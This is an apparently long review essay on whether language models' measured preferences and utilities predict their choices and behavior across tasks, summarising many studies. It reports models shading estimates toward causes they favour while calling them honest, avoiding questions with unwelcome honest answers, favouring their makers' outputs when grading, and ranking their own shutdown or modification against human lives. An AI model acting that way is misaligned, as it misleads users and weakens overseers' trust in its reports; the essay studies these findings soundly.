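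*Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) denies that Centaur is general across domains. According to the paper, Centaur receives every experiment translated into ordinary language, with each output added to the text before the next step. A researcher therefore has to decide what to include in the translation, and anything left out cannot affect the prediction.

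Centaur's tests were also easier than McFadden's forecast. Centaur could use a person's earlier choices in the new task, while McFadden had no BART journeys to learn from. A new cover story doesn't change the incentives, so a model that had only memorized people's habits could pass. The instructions also often state what players should try to achieve, such as winning as many points as possible, and Centaur may be using that information much as a goal-based model would. Its success is good evidence that predicting choices in new tasks doesn't require a formula for utility, but weaker evidence that goals are unnecessary. A stricter test would reverse the payoffs partway through a familiar task and have Centaur predict people's choices before it had seen any choices made under the new payoffs.

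### What each approach needs

| Approach | Data it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Structural model | Choices under the current rules, with enough variation in prices, wages or odds to show what people want | People care about something the formula omits, or decide differently from how it assumes |
| Random forest and similar methods | Many cases that resemble the ones to predict | The new cases lie outside the range of the old ones |
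| Averages from an earlier experiment | An experiment on the same policy somewhere else | The new place differs in ways that the averages ignore |
| Language model trained on behavior | Millions of choices from many tasks, and a written description of the new one | The description omits something important, and possibly when incentives change |

A structural model can also look reliable only because researchers have tested it on similar cases. Liang describes a model of simple games in which each player chooses the action with the highest average payoff, assuming the opponent picks at random. The model predicted play in existing experiments very well. Drew Fudenberg and Liang then trained an algorithm to look for games where the model would fail, and recruited people to play them. The model predicted their choices badly, although their behavior followed a consistent pattern that another model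 could explain.

Pattern-fitting can help repair models like this one. Fudenberg and Liang looked at games that a machine learning model predicted correctly and the original model did not, and noticed that players were avoiding risky actions. When they added a dislike of risk to the original model, it matched the machine learning model's accuracy and also predicted new games well.

Goals can also make up for missing data in a pattern-fitting model. *Teaching Economics to the Machines* describes a neural network that learns from artificial data generated by a structural model before it trains on real data. It priced financial options substantially better than either the structural model or a network trained only on real data. The structural model doesn't have to be exactly right, because real data can correct its errors where there is enough of it.

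## Do a language model's measured preferences survive a change of task?

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, ran the first budget-choice tests on GPT-3.5. In each run, the model made 25 choices about how to divide 100 points between two goods at varying prices. The goods were two risky assets, payments now and in a month, money for itself and for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. The model's average efficiency index was at least 0.997 for all four pairs, compared with 0.963 to 0.985 for people who faced the same decisions.

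These scores depended on how the question stated the prices. When the researchers wrote them as points per unit instead of units per point, the budgets stayed the same, but the average index fell to between 0.70 and 0.90. In three of the four areas, GPT-3.5 no longer reliably bought less of a good when its price rose. People's scores fell too, but by less. Telling GPT-3.5 to act as an elderly or a female decision maker did not change its consistency, but a later study by Wen, summarized in *Revealed Rationality*, found that assigning roles such as "economist" made models' choices substantially less consistent.

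### From paired choices to utilities

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked about a much wider range of outcomes. They described two at a time, such as receiving a kayak and a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked which the model would prefer, allowing only A or B as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders because models often favor whichever option comes first. Their 500 outcomes make almost 125,000 pairs, so they used an algorithm to choose the most informative ones, mostly pairs whose utilities seemed close and whose outcomes had appeared in few earlier questions.

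They then fitted a formula based on the work of the psychologist Louis Thurstone in the 1920s. It treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the model prefers x to y is

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the means are 1 apart and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time. If both variances are 2, the figure is 69%. The Bradley–Terry formula for reward models is similar, but it has no separate noise level for each outcome.

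The formula fits well only if a model's choices nearly form a single ranking. Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models and found that it fitted the larger models' choices better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of outcomes formed a cycle of preferences. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) used the same method on narrower sets of outcomes, and each of its 28 fitted utility functions predicted more than 85% of the choices held back for testing. A good fit does not show that these preferences guide what a model does.

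Mazeika and colleagues concluded that language models have value systems "in a meaningful sense". They also calculated exchange rates between goods by fitting a curve U = a ln N + b for each good, where U is utility and N is quantity, and finding the quantities of two goods that had equal utility. For GPT-4o, about 10 American lives had the same utility as one Japanese life. These exchange rates magnify small differences in b. If a is 1 for both goods, a rate of 10 to 1 means that their values of b differ by 2.3, and a difference of 1.4 would give a rate of only 4 to 1.

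To test whether the utilities were stable, the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typos, reworded the instructions and changed the labels on the options. They also placed the questions after long, unrelated software engineering logs. The utilities barely changed. But in every version, the model was still only answering a question about what it preferred.

### The same choice inside different tasks

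In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had models choose between two options as part of a writing task. In four versions of the prompt, they told the model before the options that it was working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. After the options, they told it to reason within that task, and it could write up to 768 tokens (word fragments) before choosing A or B. A fifth version contained only the question. The experiment covered five models and more than 1.2 million choices.

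Half of these choices were between countries. The models compared 15 countries on six questions, such as which has cooler people, which has a more interesting culture and which has a higher life expectancy. For each model and question, the researchers tested whether each pair of tasks produced different rankings, which makes 300 comparisons (5 models × 6 questions × 10 pairs of tasks). They found a statistically significant difference in 37% of the comparisons, while chance alone would produce about 5%.

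On Llama 3.3 70B, changing the task produced a significant difference in 22 of 60 comparisons (37%), while paraphrasing the question did so in 3 of 30 (10%). Changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's outputs are, did so in 8 of 150 (5%), no more than expected by chance. The researchers ran the paraphrasing and temperature tests only on this model, which was the most sensitive to context of the four with public weights. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more sensitive still, with significant differences in 33 of 60 comparisons, and the smallest model was the least sensitive, with 15.

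A statistically significant difference can still be small. The gap between the average ranks of richer and poorer countries (the "Global North" and "Global South") moved from task to task by about 1.9 places out of 15 on the four subjective questions, but by only 0.4 places on the two factual ones.

In the other half of the experiment, Trhlik and colleagues repeated Mazeika and colleagues' method with 50 outcomes. The overall ranking was very similar from task to task, with an average correlation of 0.96, but 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. The table averages the results over all five models and every pair of tasks.

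| Kind of outcome | Average change in rank, out of 50 | Share of changes that are significant |
|---|---|---|
| Animals saved | 3.1 | 34% |
| Human lives saved, by region | 2.9 | 24% |
| The model's own shutdown or modification | 2.7 | 22% |
| AI systems gaining resources or access | 2.7 | 19% |
| Money gained or owed | 2.1 | 20% |
| World events, such as nuclear war | 1.4 | 7% |

Someone who had measured a model's utilities with bare questions could therefore predict fairly safely that it would rank saving a life above receiving money, even in a news article. Their predictions would be less accurate about which region's lives the model ranks higher, or how it ranks its own continuation against a human life. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions. It did so for two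 regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other three versions.

The high overall correlation supports the accuracy of predictions based on measured utilities, but it is little evidence of their advantage over predictions made without them. Almost anyone could guess that a model ranks a cure for Alzheimer's disease above a debt of $1 million, just as everyone already knew that Dennett's lectern would stay put. Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models' utilities resemble each other, so a forecaster could probably predict much of one model's ranking from another's. Measuring a particular model's utilities would be most useful for predicting close choices within a category, which are also the choices that change most with the task.

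The bare question was not a neutral baseline either. Only the Reddit post produced utility rankings that differed more from those in the other tasks. In the country experiment, each model favored the Global North more when asked the bare question than it did on average. Few users ask a model bare questions, and a utility function measured with them describes how the model answers that kind of question.

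### Stable rankings, unstable amounts

Trhlik and colleagues also compared how much a model values one outcome relative to another, setting the utility of "no change" at zero and dividing one outcome's utility by the other's. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio across the five tasks was 2.47 times the smallest. The value of a human life relative to a large sum of money varied by a factor of about 1.9.

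The 2.47 compares the two most extreme of five tasks. Between two tasks picked at random, the typical difference was a factor of 1.55. Because the estimates are noisy, the five would differ somewhat even if the task had no effect. For a tenth of outcome pairs the factor was above 22, probably in many cases because one outcome's utility was close to zero, so a slight change in it greatly changed the ratio. Even so, a forecaster shouldn't expect an exchange rate measured in one task to hold to within 50% in another.

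The amounts a model gives can be inconsistent even when the task stays the same. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of a traveler or tenant and asked about flights, apartments and hotel rooms in two ways. They asked for the most the person would pay for an item. They also showed two items with their prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them.

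Suppose two flights each cost $250, and a model answers that a traveler would pay up to $300 for flight A and $380 for flight B. Flight B is the better deal by $80, so the model should also answer that B's price could rise by $80 before the traveler became indifferent between the two flights. If it answers $30, no single set of dollar values fits all three answers.

Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times to average out random variation, then searched for the dollar values that best fit all the answers. For each of the six models, they could reject the hypothesis of a perfect fit. The remaining error averaged 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, but 19% to 45% for hotels. Depending on the model, answers to the two kinds of question differed detectably in 42% to 88% of 48 comparisons, but clearly favored opposite items in only 2% to 13%. The dollar amounts were therefore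 much less reliable than the choices they implied.

These models were estimating someone else's preferences, so their errors may come from how they interpret that person rather than from any preferences of their own. The test also assumes that an extra dollar is always worth the same. Ford and colleagues did not test people, and it is unclear whether people would do better, since the amount they say they would pay also depends on how the question is asked.

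Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found the same split between rankings and amounts in choices with new options. Twelve models chose between investment portfolios, each with a stated average return and level of risk. All of them favored a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk than the alternative. For 11 of them, at least 95% of the preference chains the researchers checked had no cycles.

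They then added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others in every respect. For a consistent chooser of the kind that the softmax rule describes, this should not change the odds between the original two. Buchanan and Foster score each model with

2 ÷ (1 + e^|D|)

where D is the change in the logarithm of those odds, so a score of 1 means no change. Average scores ranged from 0.92 down to 0.12. A score of 0.12 corresponds to a roughly 15-fold change in the odds. A model that had picked A over B 60% of the time might then pick it 96% of the time, or only 9%. If it had picked A almost every time, the useless third option would rarely change the outcome. Like a change of task, an extra option matters most when a choice is close.

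A single measure of each model's dislike of risk described most of its portfolio choices well. This measure varied almost fourfold between models, so it would help predict which models choose safer portfolios. But the models had to answer with a single token, without reasoning first, and all the choices were about investments. People's dislike of risk often doesn't carry over from one area of life to another, and we can't tell from these results whether a model's does.

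### Choices that models have to carry out

When a model ranks outcomes such as kayaks and nuclear wars, its ranking has no consequences for it. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, therefore made 20 models perform the tasks they chose. In one experiment, a model could do a short version of a task or one twice as long. Most models chose the short version more often for tedious tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative ones, such as writing metaphors, even when both required the same amount of text.

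In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. A forecaster who assumed they wanted to be helpful would have been partly right. They favored questions that allowed a more helpful answer and avoided those where an answer might cause harm. But they also strongly avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. Other things being equal, a model would pass over such a question about 86% of the time.

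One result suggests that some preferences survive a change of task. Wang and colleagues asked models to write whatever they liked, then constructed questions that would lead to similar texts. Nearly every model chose these questions over all nine categories of questions that people had actually asked, so the models' free writing predicted which questions they chose to answer. The preference might just be for familiar kinds of text, but it could still be used to predict models' choices.

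How the models used free time depended on the tools they had. When they could only write, 84% of their essays were contemplative, on themes such as memory and attention. When they could also browse the web and run programs, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to produce mathematical pictures, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. Models also agreed less about which professional tasks to take on, with typical correlations of 0.5 to 0.6, than about which questions to answer, where the median correlation was 0.79. Another model's preferences are therefore a weaker baseline for predicting which tasks a model will choose than for predicting which questions it will choose.

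### One set of values or several?

A model whose choices differ between a Reddit post and a school essay may have a single objective, to write what suits the task, just as a novelist with one set of values can write both kind and cruel characters. Alternatively, it may have learned different values from different kinds of text, and the task may determine which ones it acts on. Trhlik and colleagues lean toward the second explanation and describe a model's preferences as a "family of stances". They acknowledge that they did not separate a change in preferences from a change in the model's estimate of what the user expects.

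Some context effects are easy to explain with a single objective. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, had models choose hotel rooms for a user and calculated the monetary value the models placed on each feature. These values rose when the user was on a business trip at a company's expense and fell when the user was a student on a budget. They also rose or fell with the prices of rooms the user had chosen before. An assistant that always tried to serve its user would make these adjustments. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) found that three models' advice on everyday dilemmas also varied with context. All three favored exploration and growth over benevolence and connection, but they gave security more weight in advice aimed at women and growth more weight in advice about careers.

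The country rankings are harder to interpret. All five models ranked the Global South higher in a video script than they did on average. This shift would appear if the models had learned that video scripts celebrate less familiar places, but also if they had absorbed different values from the scripts in their training data.

Neither explains why the task should affect answers about facts. Yet for Claude Sonnet 4.6, changing the task produced significant differences in 14 of 20 comparisons about democracy and life expectancy, but only 19 of 40 about subjective qualities. The differences on factual questions were small, but they suggest that the task also affects how a model reaches an answer. Trhlik and colleagues found that models writing a news article settled on an answer about halfway through their reasoning, while those writing a video script or answering the bare question did so in the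 last third. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the planner may have changed rather than the goal.

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence, from inside the models. It examines what happens when a prompt gives a model a persona, such as an evil character. The researchers recorded which tasks two models chose without a persona and fitted utilities to those choices. They then trained a probe, a simple formula that estimates a task's utility from the model's internal activity. On new tasks, its estimates correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 for one model and 0.94 for the other.

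In the first of these models, Gemma 3 27B, the evil persona's preferences correlated slightly negatively with the default ones, at −0.15. The probe's estimates correlated with the evil persona's preferences at +0.24, though a probe that had learned only the default assistant's preferences should have had a correlation of about −0.15. The researchers also changed the model's choices by adding the pattern the probe had found to the model's internal activity for one task and subtracting it for the other. On average across six personas, the model then chose the first task about 95% of the time, compared with about 5% when the researchers swapped the addition and subtraction.

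Personas with different preferences therefore seem to share part of the mechanism that rates options. They may not share underlying values, since Gilg and colleagues looked for a set of preferences common to all the personas and found no clear evidence of one. The overlap in mechanism is also limited, because a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the evil persona's preferences. But assigning a model a character is a stronger intervention than asking it for a news article, so different writing tasks may have more in common than these personas do.

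A researcher can always describe a model as having one set of values by letting its utility function depend on the task as well as the outcome, but that description doesn't help predict the model's choices in an untested task. A single objective helps a forecaster only if it predicts how preferences will shift in a new task. Trhlik and colleagues have published their data, so others could test whether it does by using four of the tasks to predict choices in the fifth. A forecast based on what suits the fifth task would have to beat a simple average of the model's choices in the other four.

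## Do a language model's measured preferences predict what it does?

Even when Trhlik and colleagues asked for news articles and video scripts, the models had to pick one of two outcomes. Forecasters often want to predict behavior that isn't an explicit choice, such as how good a model's work will be or which option its advice will favor. Several experiments in 2026 therefore measured a model's preferences in one conversation and looked for their effects in another.

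### Better prizes, same work

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman tested whether models do better work for outcomes they prefer. They fitted utilities to seven models' choices among political policies and among ways of saving lives that differed in the religion, nationality or species of those saved. On average, the utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices held back for testing.

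Each model then entered a writing contest. According to the prompt, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's essay won. The model wrote one essay for an outcome in the top third of its own ranking and another for an outcome in the bottom third. It did the same with grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. Three other language models judged each pair without seeing the prizes.

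More than half of the pairs were ties. In the rest, the work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. Utilities that predicted choices very accurately were therefore hardly better than chance at predicting which piece of work would be better.

An experiment can also show no effect because its tasks or judges are insensitive. To check, Zhou and Ackerman kept the prize the same in both prompts and added a plain request for effort to one. The work done with the request won 76.8% of the time, so the models could do better and the judges could detect the improvement. Work done when the prompt called the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" won 61.2% of the time.

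The less preferred prizes had not already motivated the models to do their best, since work done for highly ranked outcomes won only 48.6% of the time against the ordinary prompt, which the request for effort had easily beaten. Pairs with larger differences in utility did not reliably show a stronger effect, as they should have if the differences had been too small to matter. The tenth of pairs with the largest differences had the highest win rate, 57.3%, but the rate did not rise steadily across the others. Letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference either.

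Offering a better prize also barely changed the texts. It made incident reports less than 2 words longer on average, while asking for effort made them about 66 words longer.

In one control, the models did respond to what the sponsor would fund. When the prize was a harmful cause, their work won only 40.5% of the time against work done for no prize, even after the researchers removed refusals. But most of the low-ranked prizes in the main test were still good outcomes, such as saving one person instead of a thousand, and a model may do worse work for a harmful cause without doing better work for the more valuable of two good ones. A forecaster could have predicted the effect of harmful causes from the models' safety training, without fitting any utilities.

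### Answers that lean toward a model's values

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found in *Value Leakage* that models' values affect their answers even when the user wants an unbiased one. In one test, a user asks for the most accurate estimate of a quantity, such as how many spots all the world's giraffes have. The user also mentions a bet in which the user and a friend will donate to a good cause if the estimate is above a threshold, and to a bad one otherwise. Other prompts swap the two causes. The threshold is the model's median estimate when nobody mentions a bet, so an unbiased model's estimate should favor the good cause half of the time.

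Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro landed there about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6 did so 58% of the time. In one case, the good cause would get the money only if Claude Opus 4.6 gave an estimate below 40 million. The model started at 54 million and gradually lowered its estimate to 36 million, while repeatedly describing the estimates as honest in its reasoning.

Smaller biases appeared in more realistic tests. Claude models gave a lower probability that the AI bubble would burst when the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic, which makes Claude, than when the user named another company. In another test, a user with an interesting job and a better-paid but duller offer asked for relevant research. When the offer came from Anthropic, 50% of Claude Fable 5's answers cited a paper on how employees can make their own jobs more meaningful, compared with 15% when the user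 would be leaving Anthropic.

The researchers also had coding agents grade answers that all came from the same model but were labeled with different models' names. On a set of math proofs, Claude Code picked answers labeled as an older Claude model's 37% of the time and answers labeled as a comparable OpenAI model's 26% of the time. OpenAI's Codex showed no preference for answers labeled as OpenAI's on the proofs, but it did on a set of general questions.

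The assumption that every model favors its maker would have led to poor predictions. GPT models showed no bias toward OpenAI outside the grading test, and Gemini was slightly biased against Google. For most of these tests, Betley and colleagues inferred a model's values from the same answers that the values were supposed to explain. They also developed most of the tests by trying them on Claude models first. The results are good evidence that values can affect answers, but weaker evidence that preferences measured elsewhere can predict those answers.

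Two of their tests did measure preferences separately. In one, models rated 100 leisure activities and then, in a new conversation, picked between two of them for a group of friends who had asked for a completely random choice. GPT-5.5's ratings correlated at 0.82 with how often it picked each activity. Someone who knew the ratings could therefore have predicted its picks much better than someone who expected it to choose at random, as instructed.

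That advantage shrank when the model had other tools. When GPT-5.5 could look up the exact time and use the digits as a source of randomness, the correlation fell to 0.53. It often looked up the time before deciding which digits would mean which activity. With a coin-flipping tool, the correlation was 0.14. The model's preferences had presumably not changed, but a small change in its options removed most of their predictive value. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias in this test when they reasoned for as long as possible.

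The other test was exploratory and measured effort. Betley and colleagues asked models to send a small amount of Bitcoin to various recipients with a tool that always returned an error, and counted how many attempts each model made before giving up. The number of attempts correlated with the model's stated liking for a donation to that recipient (0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro). With fewer than 20 recipients, the lowest of these correlations could easily be due to chance. Claude and Gemini also made the most attempts when they could choose the recipient themselves, and their liking for the recipients they chose did not explain the extra attempts.

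### When do preferences affect behavior?

The contest and the Bitcoin test used different models, which might explain their different results. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) provides a better comparison because it reports both kinds of result in the same five models. The researchers first had each model rank 72 entities that might receive donations. Then, in separate conversations, they asked it which of two entities a user should donate to. The rankings from the two kinds of question correlated at 0.94 to 0.98. When the researchers asked how to divide $100,000 among 36 of the entities, the amounts correlated with the preferences at 0.80 to 0.91.

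The models also refused to give advice more often when a question involved entities they ranked low. The researchers repeated each question up to 100 times until they got an answer, and the number of attempts correlated with the preference rankings at 0.57 to 0.83.

The results for task performance were mixed. The models answered yes-or-no questions about short passages after reading that each correct answer would help the user win money for a particular entity. Two models were more accurate when they preferred the entity, one was less accurate, and two showed no significant relationship. In the two that did better, accuracy rose fairly consistently with preference (correlations of 0.55 and 0.64), but Slama and colleagues put the differences in accuracy at less than one percentage point. Preferences had no detectable effect on longer tasks that required the models to act as agents.

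| What the model did | How it could affect the outcome | Link with preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Advised a user where to donate | By naming the recipient | Correlation of 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Picked an activity "at random" without tools | By naming the activity | Correlation of 0.82 for GPT-5.5 |
| Retried a failed transfer | By trying until one attempt worked | Correlation of 0.42 to 0.62 |
| Answered reading questions for a donation | By getting more answers right | Under one percentage point, in mixed directions |
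| Wrote for a prize | By writing better than its rivals | Won 51.2% of decided comparisons |

Preferences predicted behavior best when the model's answer decided the outcome. This may be partly because these tests resemble the original measurement. "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are nearly the same question. Slama and colleagues also told the models that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged them to use their own preferences.

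How directly a model's work influences an outcome doesn't fully explain when its preferences predict its behavior. A forecast about the AI bubble affects Anthropic only if the user acts on it, yet Claude's forecasts were biased. Harmful prizes also led to worse writing, although the model's work influenced the outcome no more directly than with other prizes.

Preferences may also matter when a question has many defensible answers. An estimate of giraffe spots is hard to check, so a model can skew it without making an obvious mistake, whereas a reading question has a right answer. But this doesn't explain why better prizes didn't improve the essays, since an essay can also be good in many ways. A cleaner test would offer one model the same two outcomes, first as the stakes of a bet on its estimate and then as prizes for its essay.

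Different models often have similar preferences, so the high correlations for donation advice don't show whether predicting a model's advice requires measuring that particular model's preferences. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about the writing contest, describes the preferences it measured as similar across models and mostly intuitive, such as preferring to save elephants over cockroaches.

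### From choice tests to games

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) compared three models' preferences in standard choice tests with how the same models then behaved in three games where their goals can conflict. It used 15 tests, some with budgets like Andreoni and Miller's, to estimate how much weight the models gave to their own earnings, a partner's earnings, equality and the environment.

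In each round, the model and a scripted partner get 10 tokens each and choose a number from 0 to 10. In the public goods game, the number is how many tokens they contribute. Each contributed token returns less than one token to the contributor but more than one to the pair. In the collective-risk game, both players may lose part of what they keep if their joint contribution is too small. In the common-pool game, the number is how much effort they put into harvesting a shared stock, which can collapse if they take too much. The choices also affect an environmental score that doesn't count toward anyone's earnings. The prompt states the rules and how the partner will behave.

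A low contribution can have several causes. The model may not care about its partner, or it may have failed to plan ahead for a partner who copies its last move. An observer who assumed perfect planning would mistake the second for selfishness. Abels and colleagues therefore estimate preferences and decision errors together. Apart from a constant factor, their utility function is

U = m[(1 − a)X + aY] − q|X − Y| + gE

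where X is the model's earnings, Y is the partner's earnings and E is the environmental score. The weights m, q and g measure concern for money, equality and the environment. Their sizes add up to 1, and q is negative for a model that likes inequality. The number a is the share of the concern for money that goes to the partner's earnings.

Five more numbers describe how the model turns these preferences into moves: how reliably it picks better moves, how much it discounts later rounds, how often it considers only the current round, how strongly it tends to repeat itself, and how often it picks at random. The probability of a move is

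P = (1 − ε)[(1 − ω)P_full + ωP_one] + ε ÷ 11

where ε is the chance of a random pick among the 11 moves and ω is the chance of considering only the current round. P_full and P_one are the probabilities of the move with and without planning ahead. For example, suppose a model would contribute 5 tokens 60% of the time when it plans ahead and 10% of the time when it doesn't. If ω is 0.2 and ε is 0.11, it contributes 5 tokens 45.5% of the time. The researchers looked for the combinations of preferences and errors that gave the highest probabilities to the moves the model actually made, starting from the assumption that large errors were unlikely.

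In the choice tests, all three models gave a partner's earnings about as much weight as their own and gave the environment a lot of weight. But in the games, they gave almost no weight to the partner's earnings and much less to the environment. Poor planning can't fully explain this difference, because it remained in the final round, when there were no later rounds to plan for. In every game, the models earned more for themselves in that round than the choice tests had predicted.

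The researchers also gave the models personas with specified preferences. For a persona that cared only about the environment, the weight g should be 1. Averaged over the three models, the estimate was 0.945 in the choice tests, 0.879 in the public goods game and 0.985 in the collective-risk game, but only 0.423 in the common-pool game. A prediction based on the collective-risk game would therefore have overestimated how much the persona's choices in the common-pool game would favor the environment. However, the common-pool game may not distinguish well between concern for the environment and concern for money, because harvesting less can protect the stock and also raise the player's own earnings. The low estimate therefore may not mean that the models changed their goal.

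Preferences nevertheless carried over from game to game better than from the choice tests to the games, especially for money and the environment. Abels and colleagues used the preferences and decision errors they had fitted in one game, without adjustment, to predict moves in another. In most comparisons, these predictions were more accurate than those of a perfect planner with exactly the preferences in the persona's instructions. Models fitted in the collective-risk game, which shares features with both other games, transferred best.

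Part of this success probably came from the persona's instructions, which the models received in both games. The perfect planner is also a weak baseline because it assumes the model makes no mistakes, and it too attributes a goal to the model. The comparison therefore doesn't show that attributing goals predicts better than a method that doesn't use them. Still, copying a model's usual number from one game to the other would probably predict badly, because a high number means giving more in the public goods game and taking more in the common-pool game. A forecaster who knows the model's goal can at least work out whether it calls for a high or low number in each game.

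Allowing for decision errors also improved predictions of new choices within each game. Letting the preferences differ from the persona's instructions improved them further. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that fitting preferences and errors together doesn't prove they have separated the two correctly, which is the problem Armstrong and Mindermann identified.

Sometimes a model has the information it needs and doesn't act on it. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how a 20-billion-parameter model found its way through a grid with walls, a key and a locked door. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then moved toward the wall anyway. The researchers used inverse reinforcement learning to infer the model's goals from its moves. These goals predicted 45.2% of its new moves when it reasoned first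 and 29.2% when it had to move immediately. Guessing among the four directions would predict 25%.

### What models report about themselves

Asking a model about its goals is easier than inferring them from its choices, but the answers can be misleading. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, tested this with medical decisions. They asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, separately, whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer the decision. From the answers, they estimated how much weight each model gave to avoiding a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral.

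Suppose a model rates missing an illness as four times as bad as a false alarm. If it can't defer, it should diagnose whenever the probability of illness is above 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20%. If it diagnoses only above 50%, its decisions imply that the two errors are equally bad. Yamin and colleagues found that every model they tested had difficulty reporting the error ratings that best explained its decisions. Ratings inferred from decisions described the models' actions substantially better than the stated ratings did.

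Questions about specific behavior can be more predictive. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, gave 11 models questionnaires and four behavioral tasks on risk-taking, honesty about confidence, sycophancy (yielding to other people's opinions) and implicit bias. They ran each model many times with different random seeds, temperatures and system prompts, and checked whether its answers and behavior changed together.

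When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, answers to questions about a specific behavior predicted that behavior about as well as they do for people. The average correlation was 0.40 over the first three tasks, ranging from 0.22 for risk-taking to 0.67 for honesty. Answers to questions about broad personality traits, such as agreeableness, predicted almost nothing. For implicit bias the correlation was −0.59, so a model tended to give more stereotyped answers when it reported a stronger intention to avoid bias. The average correlation also varied by model, from 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

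A model that answers a questionnaire and then does a task in the same conversation can read its answers, which may influence what it does. So Kocielnik and colleagues repeated the test with the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations, which is closer to how a developer would test a model before release. The relationship between answers and behavior held for honesty and implicit bias but collapsed for sycophancy.

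The tasks also differed in how stable a model's behavior was from one conversation to the next. Implicit bias was almost the same, honesty was partly stable, and sycophancy wasn't stable at all. So self-reports kept their predictive power only where the behavior was at least partly stable. In those cases, a record of what the model did last time might predict as well as the questionnaire or better, so the result is weak evidence that self-reports have an advantage.

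Detailed personas made the models' questionnaire answers more consistent between conversations, but did not make their behavior match those answers more closely. A developer who tested a persona only by questionnaire could therefore get the same answers every time and still mispredict the model's behavior.

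## Are more capable models easier or harder to predict, and does task length matter?

Forecasts about AI agents usually concern models that are more capable than those already tested and that work on longer tasks. Two studies seem to disagree about whether such models will be easier to predict. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, found that a capable model's answers fit together, so an observer who has seen some can predict the others. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, found that models' mistakes become more random as the models reason for longer, and that larger models do not reliably avoid this.

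### One belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder tested whether a single number, interpreted as a model's degree of belief in a claim, can predict the model's answers to many different questions. The claims concerned whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and which of two versions of a social science experiment had the higher average result.

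Each domain had 500 cases, and nine models answered 16 questions about each case. Three questions asked how likely the event was, as a number, on a five-point scale or as a choice between five ranges. One asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 asked for a decision under stated conditions, in three framings. For example, one prompt told the model to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 20%. Another said that missing a sick patient was four times as bad as screening a healthy one. A third offered a bet that won 4 points if the patient was sick and lost 1 point otherwise. A model that follows the instructions should say yes in all three when it thinks the probability is above 20%.

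Let z be the model's belief, τ the threshold in the prompt, and p the probability that the model says yes. To predict answers in new framings and domains, Smolin and Wilder used the formula

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α + β[ln(z ÷ (1 − z)) − ln(τ ÷ (1 − τ))]

where α is a general leaning toward yes and β measures how sharply the model's choices change at the threshold. Suppose a model thinks there is a 30% chance that the patient is sick, the threshold is 20%, and α is 0. If β is 1, the model recommends screening 63% of the time. If β is 5, the figure is 94%.

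They fitted α and β in two of the domains, inferred z for each case in the third from some of the model's answers, and used z to predict other answers about the same case. They also trained on two framings and tested on the third, then changed the framing and the domain together. They measured predictions by R², the share of squared error that a prediction removes compared with always predicting the model's average answer to that question. For the most capable models, R² stayed between about 0.6 and 0.8 in all of these tests. Weaker models' answers were much harder to predict in new framings and domains than in familiar ones.

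The baseline used the average from the new domain, which a forecaster wouldn't normally have, so beating it by this much is a real advantage. But the average doesn't account for anything about the individual patient or player. A predictor that used the patient's age and medical history, or another model's answers about the same patient, would be harder to beat.

Part of the difference between strong and weak models came from how much framing affected them. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision, while the strongest models mostly treated the two alike. The strongest models also reported their beliefs well. A model's stated probability alone gave an observer over 90% of the predictive performance available from all its other answers combined.

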